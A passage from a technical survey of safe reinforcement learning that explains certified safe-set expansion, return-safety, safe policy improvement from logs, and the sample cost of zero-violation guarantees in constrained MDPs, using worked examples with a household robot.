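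In tests on a synthetic problem and a language-model task, ZO-LBPG stayed within the safety limits throughout training. A primal-dual method repeatedly exceeded them but came closer to the best achievable reward.

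## Starting from a known safe policy and allowing more as data arrive

SABRE's labels record only whether an action is safe. When safety is measured as a number, such as a speed, a distance or an expected cost, a measurement also shows how far the value is below the limit. An engineer who knows how fast that number can change can then certify policies the robot has never tried. Many methods for safe exploration work this way, starting with a few policies known to be safe and enlarging the set as data arrive.

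### One expansion step on a line

Suppose a cleaning robot crosses a tiled floor at a constant speed between 10 and 80 cm/s. The joints between the tiles make it sway, and it may tip over if the sway exceeds 10 mm. The owner knows that 10 cm/s is safe. The manufacturer guarantees that changing the speed by 1 cm/s changes the sway by at most 0.5 mm. This limit of 0.5 mm per cm/s is the smoothness constant L, also called a Lipschitz constant.

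If the robot runs at speed v₀ and measures a sway of m with an error of at most e, then the sway at any other speed v is at most

m + e + L × |v − v₀|.

The robot certifies every speed at which this bound is at most 10 mm. At 10 cm/s it measures 2 mm, with e = 1 mm. The remaining 7 mm allows an increase of 7/0.5 = 14 cm/s, so the robot certifies speeds up to 24 cm/s. It tries 24 cm/s next because that is the certified speed furthest from any measurement, where uncertainty is greatest.

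| Step | Speed tried (cm/s) | Highest possible sway there (mm) | Fastest speed certified afterwards (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 32.4 |
| 3 | 32.4 | 7.5 | 37.4 |
| 4 | 37.4 | 8.5 | 40.5 |

In this example, the true sway rises by 0.2 mm per cm/s, and each reading happens to be exact, although the robot must still allow for error. The steps get shorter as the remaining margin shrinks, and the certified speed approaches 45 cm/s. The true sway at that speed is 9 mm, and the possible error of 1 mm brings the total to the 10 mm limit. Averaging many readings until the error is at most 0.1 mm would raise the certified speed to 49.5 cm/s, close to the true limit of 50.

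If the smoothness constant L is too low, the robot can certify unsafe speeds. With L = 0.15, the first measurement would certify speeds up to about 57 cm/s, where the true sway is 11.3 mm. A constant that is too high is safe but slows the search and may leave the robot stuck at a low speed. With L = 1, the robot has certified only speeds up to 31 cm/s after four steps. If the speed dial moves in increments of 5 cm/s, the robot gets stuck at 35 cm/s with L = 0.5 and at 25 cm/s with L = 1, because the next setting is just outside the certified range.

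### Safe policies the robot cannot reach

Now suppose the sway peaks at 12 mm at 60 cm/s, where the joints shake the robot at its natural frequency. At higher speeds it falls by 0.5 mm per cm/s until it reaches 6 mm, and stays there. Speeds between 64 and 80 cm/s are therefore safe. If the robot earns v/8 per episode, it earns 10 at 80 cm/s, the fastest safe speed.

The robot can never certify these speeds from measurements below 50 cm/s. Its bound rises with distance from the measured speed, so if the bound exceeds the limit at 55 cm/s, it also exceeds it at 80. The best certified speed is about 45 cm/s, which gives a reward of 5.6, and the reward lost to certification is 4.4. More accurate readings can recover about 0.6 of this by raising the best certified speed to 50 cm/s, but the other 3.8 is lost however many readings the robot takes.

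The robot's suboptimality would still be close to 0 in a theorem that compares the robot with the best speed reachable from its starting set. Such a theorem uses a smaller comparison class than Π_safe, and that class depends on where the robot started, how smooth the engineer assumed the sway to be and how accurately the robot can measure the sway. A reader who takes "near-optimal" to mean close to the best safe policy would miss most of the loss.

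### ActSafe

ActSafe, the algorithm that As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) present in *ACTSAFE*, applies this procedure to whole policies. It learns a model of how the robot moves, with an error range for every prediction. Let P(π) be the highest expected cost of policy π under any model consistent with the data. If the cost budget is b, a policy π joins the safe set when some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

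P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ b.

D replaces the term L × |v − v₀| and bounds how much the expected cost can change when π takes different actions from π′. Part of D covers the immediate cost of those actions, and the rest covers the later costs of ending up in different states.

This second part can be large. Suppose an episode has 10 steps, no step has a cost above 1, and the new actions move each next state by at most 1% of the standard deviation of the random noise. The bound then adds 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 at each step, or 1 over the episode. With 100 steps, the same change adds 1 at each step, or 100 over the episode. In long tasks, each expansion can therefore change the policy only slightly.

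ActSafe first explores while ignoring reward. In each episode, it runs the safe policy expected to pass through the regions where its model is most uncertain. After a set number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward within the safe set. The ActSafe paper argues that chasing reward from the start may leave the safe set too small to contain a good policy.

The guarantee allows for K expansions, and R_K is the set of policies they can reach. R₀ is the starting set, and R_k adds every policy π for which some π′ in R_(k−1) satisfies

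V_c(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ b − ε,

where V_c is the true expected cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode stays within the expected-cost budget, and the final policy earns at most ε less than the best policy in R_K. The margin ε appears because the robot never learns its own dynamics exactly. The required number of exploration episodes contains the factor (K + 1)H⁶/ε², so doubling the episode length H multiplies this factor by 64.

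The guarantee also assumes that the learner starts with at least one safe policy, that the noise is Gaussian, and that the dynamics meet a formal smoothness condition with known bounds.

In simulated tasks with a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during ten episodes of exploration. A version that used the model's average prediction broke the safety limits, as did OPAX, an exploration method without safety constraints. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism.

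For control from camera images, the researchers replaced the original model with neural networks, which the theorem does not cover. They also did not require the robot to be safe during a warm-up of 200,000 of the 5 million steps. After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the budget much less than the other methods tested and earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA. In three tasks with rare rewards, ActSafe earned far more than a version that pursued only reward, and violated the budget once.

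### Sampling-Based Safe RL

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the search for the worst plausible model with a finite set of randomly drawn models. Their algorithm, SBSRL, accepts a policy only if its predicted cost is below a tightened budget in every drawn model. If enough models are drawn, at least one is very likely to be close to the true model, and the tightened budget allows for the remaining difference.

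SBSRL maximises reward from the first episode, without a separate exploration stage, but requires the chosen policy to pass through enough uncertain situations. When no safe policy can meet this requirement, there is little left to learn within the safe set, and the algorithm returns the policy with the highest predicted reward.

The main theorem has two conditions that affect the comparison. The first is that, at the start, at least one policy must have an expected cost of at most b − Δ under every model that prior knowledge allows, for some margin Δ > 0. A starting policy that only just meets the budget b is not enough.

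The second condition is path-connectedness. A policy belongs to the comparison class only if it can be changed continuously into one of the starting policies while the true cost stays at or below b − ξ all the way. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, SBSRL stays within budget in every episode, stops after finitely many episodes, and returns a policy worth at most ε less than the best in this class. The margin ξ must satisfy

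ξ > ε + ζ√d × H² × C_max/σ.

Here ζ is the allowed distance between the true dynamics and the closest sampled model, d is the number of state coordinates, C_max is the highest cost per step and σ is the noise level.

On the tiled floor, a margin of 1 mm limits the comparison class to speeds up to 45 cm/s, which is also where the step-by-step search ended. The margin can also create a gap where none exists. If the sway peaked at 9.5 mm, every speed would be safe, but a margin of 1 mm would still separate the slow speeds from the fast ones. Reducing the margin to 0.4 mm would connect them and raise the best reward in the comparison class to 10. SBSRL may still certify a policy beyond a gap if the policy is safe under all its sampled models, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

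A small margin requires a small ζ, which in turn requires a very large number of models. Suppose the state has four coordinates, and a random draw has a 1% chance of being close enough in each when the prior prediction is exactly right. If the prior may be wrong by one unit on the paper's scale, the formula requires about 2.2 billion models for 95% confidence. The experiments with Gaussian processes, the type of model the theorem covers, used 30 models. Vignola and colleagues call the formula a conservative worst case and report that far fewer models were enough in practice, but the formal guarantee does not cover these experiments.

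They compared three ways of drawing the models, with five runs of each.

| Task | Range of average final returns | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −195.6 to −185.5 | None |
| Pole on a cart | −275.1 to −274.8 | One method, with an average largest excess cost of 0.025 |

The returns are negative because the tasks penalise distance from the target. A version that applied the safety limit only to the average model violated that limit in both tasks. In the pendulum task, SBSRL approached the best return sooner than two versions of ActSafe, which explored for three and five episodes before pursuing reward.

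The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to drive round tyres to a goal, making 60 control decisions per second. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact with them. The researchers first collected 25,000 transitions with a safe but mediocre policy, then let SBSRL learn on the car for 75 episodes, and repeated the experiment three times. SBSRL earned more reward than the initial policy, and its reported cost stayed within budget throughout. A version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs during training.

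These hardware results are averages over three runs, so a single episode could have exceeded the budget without showing up in them. The car also used five neural networks in place of sampled Gaussian processes, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. In simulated benchmarks, the same version stayed within budget across 25 runs per task and collected more reward than the safe baselines, which included the method of Wendl and colleagues. In a separate test with the pole on a cart, more than five networks gave a larger safety margin but slightly reduced performance.

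### Always being able to return

Safety can also mean that the robot is able to return home. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) imagine that someone may recall the robot at a random moment. A policy is safe at level p if the robot can then get home with probability at least p. They average this probability over all the environments the robot considers possible, and the robot must use the same return policy in all of them.

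The robot needs a return policy that works without knowing which environment it is in, so it is not enough for every possible environment to have a return route. For example, the way back may be on the left in half of the possible houses and on the right in the other half. This is one reason the problem is hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that even deciding whether a policy with the required return probability exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size.

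Averaging the transition probabilities first would make the calculation easy but can make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose a door closes behind the robot when it enters the study. In half of the possible houses the door always opens from inside, and in the other half it never does, so the true probability of return is 0.5. In the averaged model, every push has a 50% chance of opening the door, so the robot appears to get out within ten pushes 99.9% of the time.

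Moldovan and Abbeel therefore plan with averaged probabilities but subtract a correction for uncertainty at each step. For every possible next state, the correction measures how far the true probability falls below its average, with cases where it is higher counted as zero, and takes the mean over the possible environments. If the door opens in 95% of houses, the total correction is 0.095 per push, and the calculated return probability v satisfies

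v = 0.95 + 0.05v − 0.095,

which gives v = 0.90. The true value is 0.95. If the owner requires 0.92, the robot must stay out of the study even though entering meets the requirement. This adds to the certification cost, and the cause is a shortcut in the calculation, not a lack of data.

In an earlier workshop version, Moldovan and Abbeel tested an approximate method on a map of hills and cliffs. The robot could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. R-max, a standard exploration algorithm that favours unknown places, got trapped in a low area. The safe explorer first checked that it could get back, and it uncovered the whole region connected to its starting point.

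Requiring a learner to be able to return is sometimes stricter than requiring it to be safe. A robot might be able to drop into a sunken living room without damage but not climb out. The return requirement keeps the robot out of the room even if the room is harmless and very dirty, so the robot loses the reward for cleaning it.

### Learning from similar situations

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) introduces ASE, an algorithm that learns about risky actions by trying similar ones where it is safe to do so. A designer supplies a list of analogies between state-action pairs and, for each analogy, a bound on how much the outcomes of the two pairs can differ. For example, a robot can learn about a rug at the top of the stairs by driving over the same kind of rug in the study.

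To rule out a fall completely, ASE also needs the assumption mentioned earlier for shields built from samples, that every possible transition has a probability of at least some known τ. Suppose τ = 0.1 and the outcome probabilities on the two rugs differ by at most τ/4 = 0.025. If the robot drives over the study rug 39 times without a particular bad outcome, we can be 95% confident that the outcome's probability there is below 0.075. Its probability on the landing rug is then below 0.1, so it must be zero.

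ASE plans a route to high reward under optimistic assumptions and follows it once the whole route is certified safe. Until then, it takes only actions that could help certify the route. ActSafe, by contrast, explores wherever it is uncertain within its safe set.

With probability at least 1 − δ, ASE never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. The number of steps on which its expected future reward falls more than ε short of the best is polynomial in the size of the problem and the other relevant quantities. The comparison is with the best policy that uses only actions from which the robot can safely return to its starting set with certainty. Roderick and colleagues exclude "safe islands", safe regions with no safe way out, because a robot could get stuck in one and collect too little reward forever.

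Analogies can let a learner reach safe actions that a search based on smoothness cannot reach because unsafe actions lie in between. In one of the paper's two test environments, the robot had to jump between five islands surrounded by dangerous cells to reach its goal. It could learn about a jump from similar actions elsewhere. On the tiled floor, running at 80 cm/s on a padded test track with the same tiles could certify the fast speeds without passing through the unsafe ones.

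The theorem depends on having enough analogies. Whenever the safe set could still grow, each unfamiliar step on the way back from the new action must closely resemble something already in the set. If the designer leaves out an important analogy, ASE may stop expanding and lose reward permanently.

The paper reports how many unsafe states each algorithm reached, averaged over five trials.

| Algorithm | Island grid | Platform game |
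|---|---|---|
| ASE and the other safe methods | 0 | 0 |
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |

ASE also took far fewer suboptimal steps than the other safe methods, which were safe versions of R-max and ε-greedy, and a simpler version of ASE that expanded its safe set in every direction. The unsafe methods also used the analogies, so the difference in safety came from how the algorithms chose actions.

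### Keeping reward close to that of the current policy

In some applications, a new policy is "safe" if it does not perform much worse than the one already running. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a chemical plant whose revenue must keep covering its expenses while new settings are tried.

Conservative exploration applies this idea to the running total. If the current policy, or baseline, is π_b and the owner accepts a loss of at most a fraction α, then after every episode n the learner must satisfy

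V(π₁) + … + V(π_n) ≥ (1 − α) × n × V(π_b).

Suppose the baseline is the long way past the staircase, worth 5, and α = 0.1. Nothing is known about a new route, so the learner must allow for a value of 0. After nine episodes on the long way, the total is 45, which is exactly the minimum required after ten, so the learner can try the new route in the tenth episode. If that route is worth 8, the total rises to 53, which is enough to try another unknown route in the next episode. With α = 0.01, the learner must complete 99 baseline episodes before its first trial.

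Each baseline episode adds to the allowance, so the rule eventually permits even a very risky trial. A gap in the safe speeds permanently cuts off part of the policy class, but this rule only delays exploration. However, it protects only the reward, which includes no penalty for a crash, so every trip on the shortcut counts as a gain.

### Changing only what the log covers well

When the learner has only a log collected by the baseline policy, it cannot test a new policy before returning it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduced SPIBB, a method that lets the new policy depart from the baseline only where the log contains enough evidence.

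Write N(s, a) for the number of times the log contains action a in state s, and N_min for a threshold the designer chooses. The rule is

π(a | s) = π_b(a | s) whenever N(s, a) < N_min.

The learner can redistribute the remaining probability in each state. Suppose the baseline drives forwards with probability 0.5, turns left with 0.3 and turns right with 0.2, and the log contains 400, 120 and 3 examples of these actions. With a threshold of 20, the new policy must still turn right with probability 0.2. It gives the other 0.8 to whichever of the first two actions has the higher estimated value.

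The allowed policies form a certified class that always includes the baseline and grows as more data is logged. The certificate covers only reward, so if the baseline regularly takes the shortcut, SPIBB can return a policy that crashes as often as the baseline does.

The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that V(π) ≥ V(π_b) − ζ, where

ζ = [4V_max/(1 − γ)] × √[(2/N_min) × log(2SA × 2^S/δ)] − G.

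V_max is the largest possible size of the discounted return, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and G is the predicted improvement over the baseline under the model estimated from the log. If G exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

Leaving G out and solving for the threshold gives the formula in *More for Less* (2023):

N_min = 32V_max² × log(2SA × 2^S/δ)/[ζ²(1 − γ)²].

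For 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 33 million examples of each state-action pair the learner may change. An older theorem requires only a quarter as many examples per pair, but it requires them for every pair, including those the baseline almost never tries. Laroche and colleagues report that the older bound was trivial in all their experiments. They treat N_min as a setting to adjust, choosing a value large enough for safety and small enough to leave room for improvement.

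A small calculation shows this trade-off. Suppose the baseline is worth 5, and each trip on a second route earns either 10 or 0. The chance of earning 10 is 60% if the route is good and 40% if it is poor, and the route is equally likely to be either. The log is equally likely to contain 1, 5, 25 or 101 trips on this route. The learner switches to the second route if the log contains at least N_min trips on it and their average reward is above 5.

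| Threshold N_min | Chance that the new policy is worse than the baseline | Average gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 6.1% | 0.25 |
| 25 | 2.2% | 0.21 |
| 101 | 0.3% | 0.12 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 25 prevents about four fifths of the failures and gives up about a quarter of the gain. Raising it further to 101 prevents most of the remaining failures but gives up over 40% of the remaining gain. The theoretical threshold is far too high to help with the choice, but a designer can repeat this calculation in a simulator with realistic logs.

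Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB 100,000 times in each environment, each time generating a random log, training a policy on it and measuring that policy's true value. They reported the mean over all runs and the mean over the worst 1%, which is low for a method that usually does well but occasionally fails disastrously. On randomly generated decision processes, SPIBB did better than the existing algorithms on both measures.

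The count rule also forces the new policy to copy the baseline's rare mistakes. If the baseline sometimes drives towards the stairs from a spot it seldom visits, the new policy must do so with the same probability. A variant of SPIBB lets the new policy reduce the probability of a rarely seen action but not increase it. The safety theorem does not apply to this variant, but in the experiments it was safer than the original and earned more reward in most cases.

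## How many episodes a guarantee of zero violations costs

Meeting a cost budget with no violation takes more data than meeting it approximately. Theorists have worked out how much more for constrained MDPs, where the budget limits expected cost. The difference depends mainly on the gap between the budget and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve.

### Relaxed and strict feasibility

Write V* for the best value that any policy can reach within the budget b. The results on constrained MDPs use two standards of success:

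- Relaxed feasibility: V(π̂) ≥ V* − ε and V_c(π̂) ≤ b + ε.
- Strict feasibility: V(π̂) ≥ V* − ε and V_c(π̂) ≤ b.

Both standards allow the reward to fall short by ε, but only the relaxed one allows the returned policy to exceed its budget. Each guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, so even a strict learner can return an unsafe policy in a small share of training runs.

In the example of the robot that has to keep off the white rug, each step on the rug has a cost of 1. Episodes have H = 10 steps, and the budget is an average of one step on the rug per episode. With ε = 1, a relaxed learner may return a policy that averages two steps on the rug per episode, while a strict learner's policy may average at most one. Suppose even the most careful policy steps on the rug once in half of all episodes, so the lowest achievable average cost is 0.5. The Slater constant ζ is the budget minus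 this lowest cost, so ζ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

### One algorithm for both standards

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, give an algorithm that meets either standard by running whole episodes. Before each episode it goes through these steps:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the counts of what followed each action in each state. The algorithm revises these estimates only when some count has doubled since the last revision.
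2. Add a bonus to the estimated reward of every action, and subtract one from its estimated cost. The bonuses are large for actions the robot has rarely tried and shrink as data accumulate.
3. Replace the budget b with b − Δ for strict feasibility, or with b + ε/2 for relaxed feasibility.
4. Adjust the multiplier μ over T rounds, as described earlier for a known model, but using these estimates and the adjusted budget. Each round produces one policy.
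5. Run an episode with a random mix of the T policies, and add the results to the counts.

After K episodes, the algorithm returns a random mix of everything it has run.

The lower cost estimates in step 2 keep the algorithm from rejecting the best safe policy because of a few unlucky observations. They also understate the costs of unsafe policies, so step 3 tightens the budget to compensate. The infrequent revisions and the rounding of μ to a fixed grid limit how many different models and policies the proof has to cover. Earlier proofs handled this less tightly and had an extra factor of √S in their regret bounds, where S is the number of states.

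### What a tighter budget costs

The bound given earlier on the reward lost through a stricter limit comes from mixing two policies: π*, the best policy within the budget, and π_c, the policy with the lowest cost, b − ζ. Suppose the robot follows π_c in a share Δ/ζ of its episodes and π* in the rest. Its expected cost is then at most

(1 − Δ/ζ) × b + (Δ/ζ) × (b − ζ) = b − Δ,

so the mix meets the tightened budget. It earns less than π* only in the episodes that follow π_c, and there it can lose at most H. The best policy for the tightened budget does at least as well as this mix, so tightening costs at most HΔ/ζ.

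In the rug example, Δ = 0.025 means following the most careful policy in 5% of episodes, which reduces reward by at most 0.5. If ζ were 0.05, the same Δ would mean following that policy in half of all episodes, which could reduce reward by up to 5. Liu and colleagues set Δ = ζε/(2H) to keep the loss at or below ε/2, so a small ζ requires a small Δ.

The number of episodes follows from Δ. Over K episodes, the algorithm underestimates its total cost by at most about √(SAH³K), where A is the number of actions and logarithms are left out. The tightened budget saves Δ per episode, or KΔ in total. The savings cover the underestimate once

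K ≥ SAH³/Δ² = 4SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²).

A relaxed learner only needs the average error per episode to fall below ε/2, which takes about 4SAH³/ε² episodes. The policy that the multiplier updates find is only approximately the best for the estimated model, but more rounds of computation can reduce that error without more episodes. Leaving out constants as well, the two bounds are

relaxed: SAH³/ε²   strict: SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²).

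The relaxed bound equals the known lower bound for learning without a constraint. The strict bound is H²/ζ² times as large. For 20 states, 4 actions, H = 10 and ε = 1, the relaxed bound is 80,000 episodes.

| Slater constant ζ | Strict bound divided by relaxed bound | Strict bound in episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 320,000 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 32 million |
| 0.05 | 40,000 | 3.2 billion |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 80 billion |

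The rug example has ζ = 0.5, and raising its budget from 1 to 5.5 steps would raise ζ to 5. The last two rows correspond to limits of 0.05 and 0.01 on the probability of a crash at the staircase. Taking the long way never causes a crash, so ζ equals the limit in each of these rows.

### When the relaxed bound is misleading

Liu and colleagues conclude that learning with small violations is no harder than learning without constraints. The formula supports this, but it uses the same ε for reward and cost, so the conclusion holds only if the owner can tolerate as much error in cost as in reward. At the staircase, ε = 1 is a reasonable tolerance for reward but useless for crashes, since no policy's crash probability can exceed 1. An owner who can accept a crash probability of 0.06 instead of 0.05 needs ε = 0.01, which raises the relaxed bound from 80,000 to 800 million episodes.

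The strict bound can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that reducing the cost by one unit may lose as much as H/ζ in reward. With a crash limit of 0.05, that is 200 units of reward per unit of probability. The actual loss at the staircase is only 25 per unit, which is the slope of the best safe value. Nobody knows this slope before training, but an engineer who did could tighten the limit by 0.02 instead of 0.0025 and still lose only 0.5 in reward. The required number of episodes would then fall by a factor of 64, from 3.2 billion to 50 million.

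### Why a better algorithm would not help

The factor of 1/ζ² comes from the difficulty of the problem rather than from a particular algorithm. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) had already studied discounted tasks with a simulator in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*. Their algorithm needs about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) queries for relaxed feasibility and SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. They proved that any algorithm for strict feasibility needs at least that many queries in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors.

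A choice between two routes shows why. The direct route earns 10 and has an expected cost close to the budget of 1. The detour earns nothing and costs 0.5, so ζ is 0.5. If the direct route costs exactly 1, the robot may always take it and earn 10. To come within ε = 1 of that, the robot must take the direct route in at least 90% of episodes. That mix is safe only if the direct route costs no more than about 1.056. A strict learner therefore has to distinguish a cost of 1 from a cost just above 1.056. A relaxed learner can take the direct route every time as long as it costs at most 2, so it never needs to make that distinction.

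In general, the learner has to know the cost to within about εζ/H, or ε(1 − γ)ζ in a discounted task. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of this tolerance, which produces the extra factor. The lower bound uses a family of decision processes that differ in a single transition probability. The learner therefore has to try every action in every state, so SA appears in the bound too.

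Liu and colleagues adapt this lower bound to episodes by replacing 1/(1 − γ) with H, and conclude that their strict bound is the best possible. As noted earlier, a lower bound for simulators also holds online, but they do not separately prove the step from discounted tasks to fixed-length episodes.

The conclusion that online learning is as easy as learning with a simulator applies only when Π contains all policies and the number of states is manageable. For a restricted class, a small spanning capacity does not guarantee that online learning is this easy.

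Both algorithms take ζ as an input, although an engineer may not know its value. Vaswani and colleagues show that about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) extra simulator queries are enough to estimate ζ to within a factor of two. This number never exceeds the order of the strict bound, because ε is at most 1/(1 − γ).

### Tasks without an end and large state spaces

Two papers from 2025 extend the comparison beyond small discounted problems. Both assume access to a simulator.

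Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, consider tasks that never end and measure reward and cost as long-run averages per step. Two other quantities replace the horizon. B bounds the expected time before the robot settles into states it will keep revisiting. The bias span, written W here, measures how much total reward or cost can differ between two starting states.

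*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) covers tasks with very many states. It assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, and its bounds depend on d, not the number of states.

| Setting | Relaxed | Strict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of H steps, online | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) | H²/ζ² |
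| Discounted, simulator | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²) |
| Average reward, simulator | SA(B + W)/ε² | SA(B + W)/(ε²ζ²) | 1/ζ² |
| Discounted with d features, simulator | d²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | d²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ζ²) | 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²) |

The ratios are more similar than they look. In the average-reward setting, ζ is already a margin per step. In an episode of H steps, the margin per step is ζ/H, and one over its square is H²/ζ². In every row, the ratio depends on the room inside the budget relative to the largest possible total cost.

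The evidence that these bounds are optimal is weaker for the newer settings. The upper bounds for average reward need an extra condition on how much the discounted values vary. The lower bound that matches the full rate under strict feasibility covers only learners that sample every action in every state equally often. For linear features, the dependence on d, ε and ζ under strict feasibility is only conjectured to be optimal, and the dependence on the horizon probably isn't optimal.

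The linear paper also gives a general rule for turning an ordinary learning method into a constrained one. If the method's error is f on the appropriate scale, the relaxed version loses at most 4f in reward, while the strict version can lose up to 16f/(ζ(1 − γ)). With f = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.5, these limits are 0.04 and 3.2 out of a possible total reward of 10, so requiring zero violations makes the reward guarantee 80 times weaker for the same method and data.

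### A safe result after unsafe training

In Liu and colleagues' theorem, "zero violation" refers to the policy that training returns. They sum each episode's expected cost minus the budget, then set the total to zero if it is negative. Cautious episodes can therefore cancel out unsafe ones, as in the regret measures that Müller and colleagues criticised.

Unsafe episodes are likely early on because, with little data, the bonuses pull the estimated costs towards zero and the multiplier tends not to rise. Suppose the robot averages three steps on the rug in each of its first 1,000 episodes, against a budget of one. It has then exceeded the budget by 2,000 steps in total. If later episodes average 0.975 steps, the robot needs 80,000 of them to bring the overall average back to 1.

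The returned policy has the same imbalance. It picks one of the 81,000 training policies at random for each episode, so in about 1.2% of episodes the robot follows a policy that averages three steps on the rug. The returned policy's expected cost is exactly 1, as the theorem requires. This may be acceptable when the cost counts steps on a rug, but the calculation is the same when it counts falls down the stairs.

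Methods that train in a simulator avoid harm during training as long as the simulator is accurate, but they also return mixes of policies. For tasks without an end, Wei and colleagues' learner draws one policy from the mix at the start and follows it forever. A household that draws an over-budget policy keeps it, as in the earlier example where the manufacturer tossed the coin at the factory.

To keep every training episode within the cost limit, the learner again needs a known safe policy. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) assumes one whose expected cost is at least κ below that limit.

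*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* uses a similar assumption. Huang and colleagues quote its regret bound as proportional to √(S³AK)/κ, leaving out powers of H. The number of episodes is then proportional to S³A/(ε²κ²), compared with SA/(ε²ζ²) for the algorithm that is safe only at the end. With 20 states, the extra factor of S² is 400. Both episode counts are upper bounds, so part of the difference may come from the proofs.

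### Does safe exploration cost almost nothing?

The title of Huang and colleagues' paper seems to contradict all of this. They study reward-free learning, in which the robot first explores without knowing the reward function, then receives one and has to compute a near-optimal policy without collecting more data. The data must therefore be good enough for every possible reward function. They require the expected cost to stay within the limit in every exploration episode, and report that this hardly increases the number of episodes.

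The SWEET algorithm keeps an upper bound U(π) on its model's prediction error for policy π. A policy is allowed if its predicted cost plus U(π) is within the limit. At first, SWEET runs only the known safe policy. Once the data show that this policy's cost is far enough below the limit, SWEET runs whichever allowed policy has the highest U(π), and it stops when U(π) is small for every allowed policy.

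SWEET can learn about unsafe policies because it can mix them with the safe one. Suppose the crash limit is 0.05 and the robot knows that the long way never crashes. It can then take an unknown route in 5% of its episodes, since the overall crash probability is at most 0.05 even if that route always crashes. Because the function U is concave, the uncertainty of this mix is at least 5% of the unknown route's uncertainty. So if no allowed policy has an uncertainty above 0.001, no policy at all can have one above 0.02.

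A limit on expected cost permits an occasional unsafe attempt, so SWEET also avoids getting stuck like the robot on the tiled floor, which could not cross a range of unsafe speeds.

The price is accuracy. The less an unsafe policy can contribute to an allowed mix, the more precisely the learner has to measure the mix. Huang and colleagues scale total reward and total cost so that neither exceeds 1 per episode. Without a safety limit, their method needs about HS²A/ε² episodes. With safe exploration, and no limit on the policy it computes afterwards, the bound becomes

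(HS²A/m²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²),

where m is the safety limit minus the lowest achievable cost. This is the Slater constant on their scale, or ζ/H on the scale used above. For small ε, safe exploration therefore multiplies the number of episodes by 1/m² = H²/ζ², the same factor that separates strict from relaxed feasibility.

So the two results agree, and the title describes the case in which m is treated as a constant. If m is 0.5, safe exploration takes about four times as many episodes. In the rug example, m is 0.05 and the factor is 400. If the policy computed afterwards must also satisfy a limit, the general bound includes a further factor of 1/m², which brings the total in the rug example to 160,000. No lower bound shows that this second factor is necessary.

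The paper's "nearly no additional" episodes are also relative to a higher baseline, because preparing for every reward already takes about S times as many episodes as learning for one known reward.

### Limits that apply at every step

An owner who wants no falls at all cannot use these bounds, because a crash limit of exactly zero makes ζ zero and the strict bound infinite. In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) instead give every move a safety value between 0 and 1, which must not exceed a limit c̄ at any step. Near stairs, for example, the value might rise as the robot gets closer to the edge. The robot observes this value with some noise. A move well below the limit still provides information about how dangerous other moves are, so the robot can learn without falling.

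An unsafe state is one with no safe action, like the narrow ledge described earlier. To keep the robot from reaching one, the algorithm, called LSVI-NEW, works backwards from the end of the episode. It permits an action only if two conditions hold for every next state that might follow:

- The highest plausible safety value of the move is at most c̄.
- The next state has at least one permitted action of its own.

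This caution could keep the robot away from good routes forever. To prevent that, LSVI-NEW adds bonuses for actions whose safety is uncertain, for actions that lead to uncertain regions later, and for uncertainty about the first move, which determines where the robot can go afterwards.

With probability at least 1 − p, where p is chosen in advance, no step of any episode breaks the limit. This guarantee is much stronger than keeping the expected cost within budget, and it needs stronger assumptions. The robot must start with a set of routes known to be safe, their safety values, and a list of the states that can follow each action, though not their probabilities. The robot may fall if the list omits a possible fall, and it may never try the best action if the list includes a fall that can't happen.

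Safety values and transition probabilities must be linear in d known features, and similar actions must have similar rewards and consequences. The robot must also be able to move gradually from a known safe action towards any other, as it can with a dial that sets its speed but not with four separate routes past a staircase. Since the safety value is linear, every setting between two safe ones is then safe, which excludes gaps like the one on the tiled floor.

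The regret against the best safe policy over K episodes is at most of order

dH³√(dK)/Δ_c.

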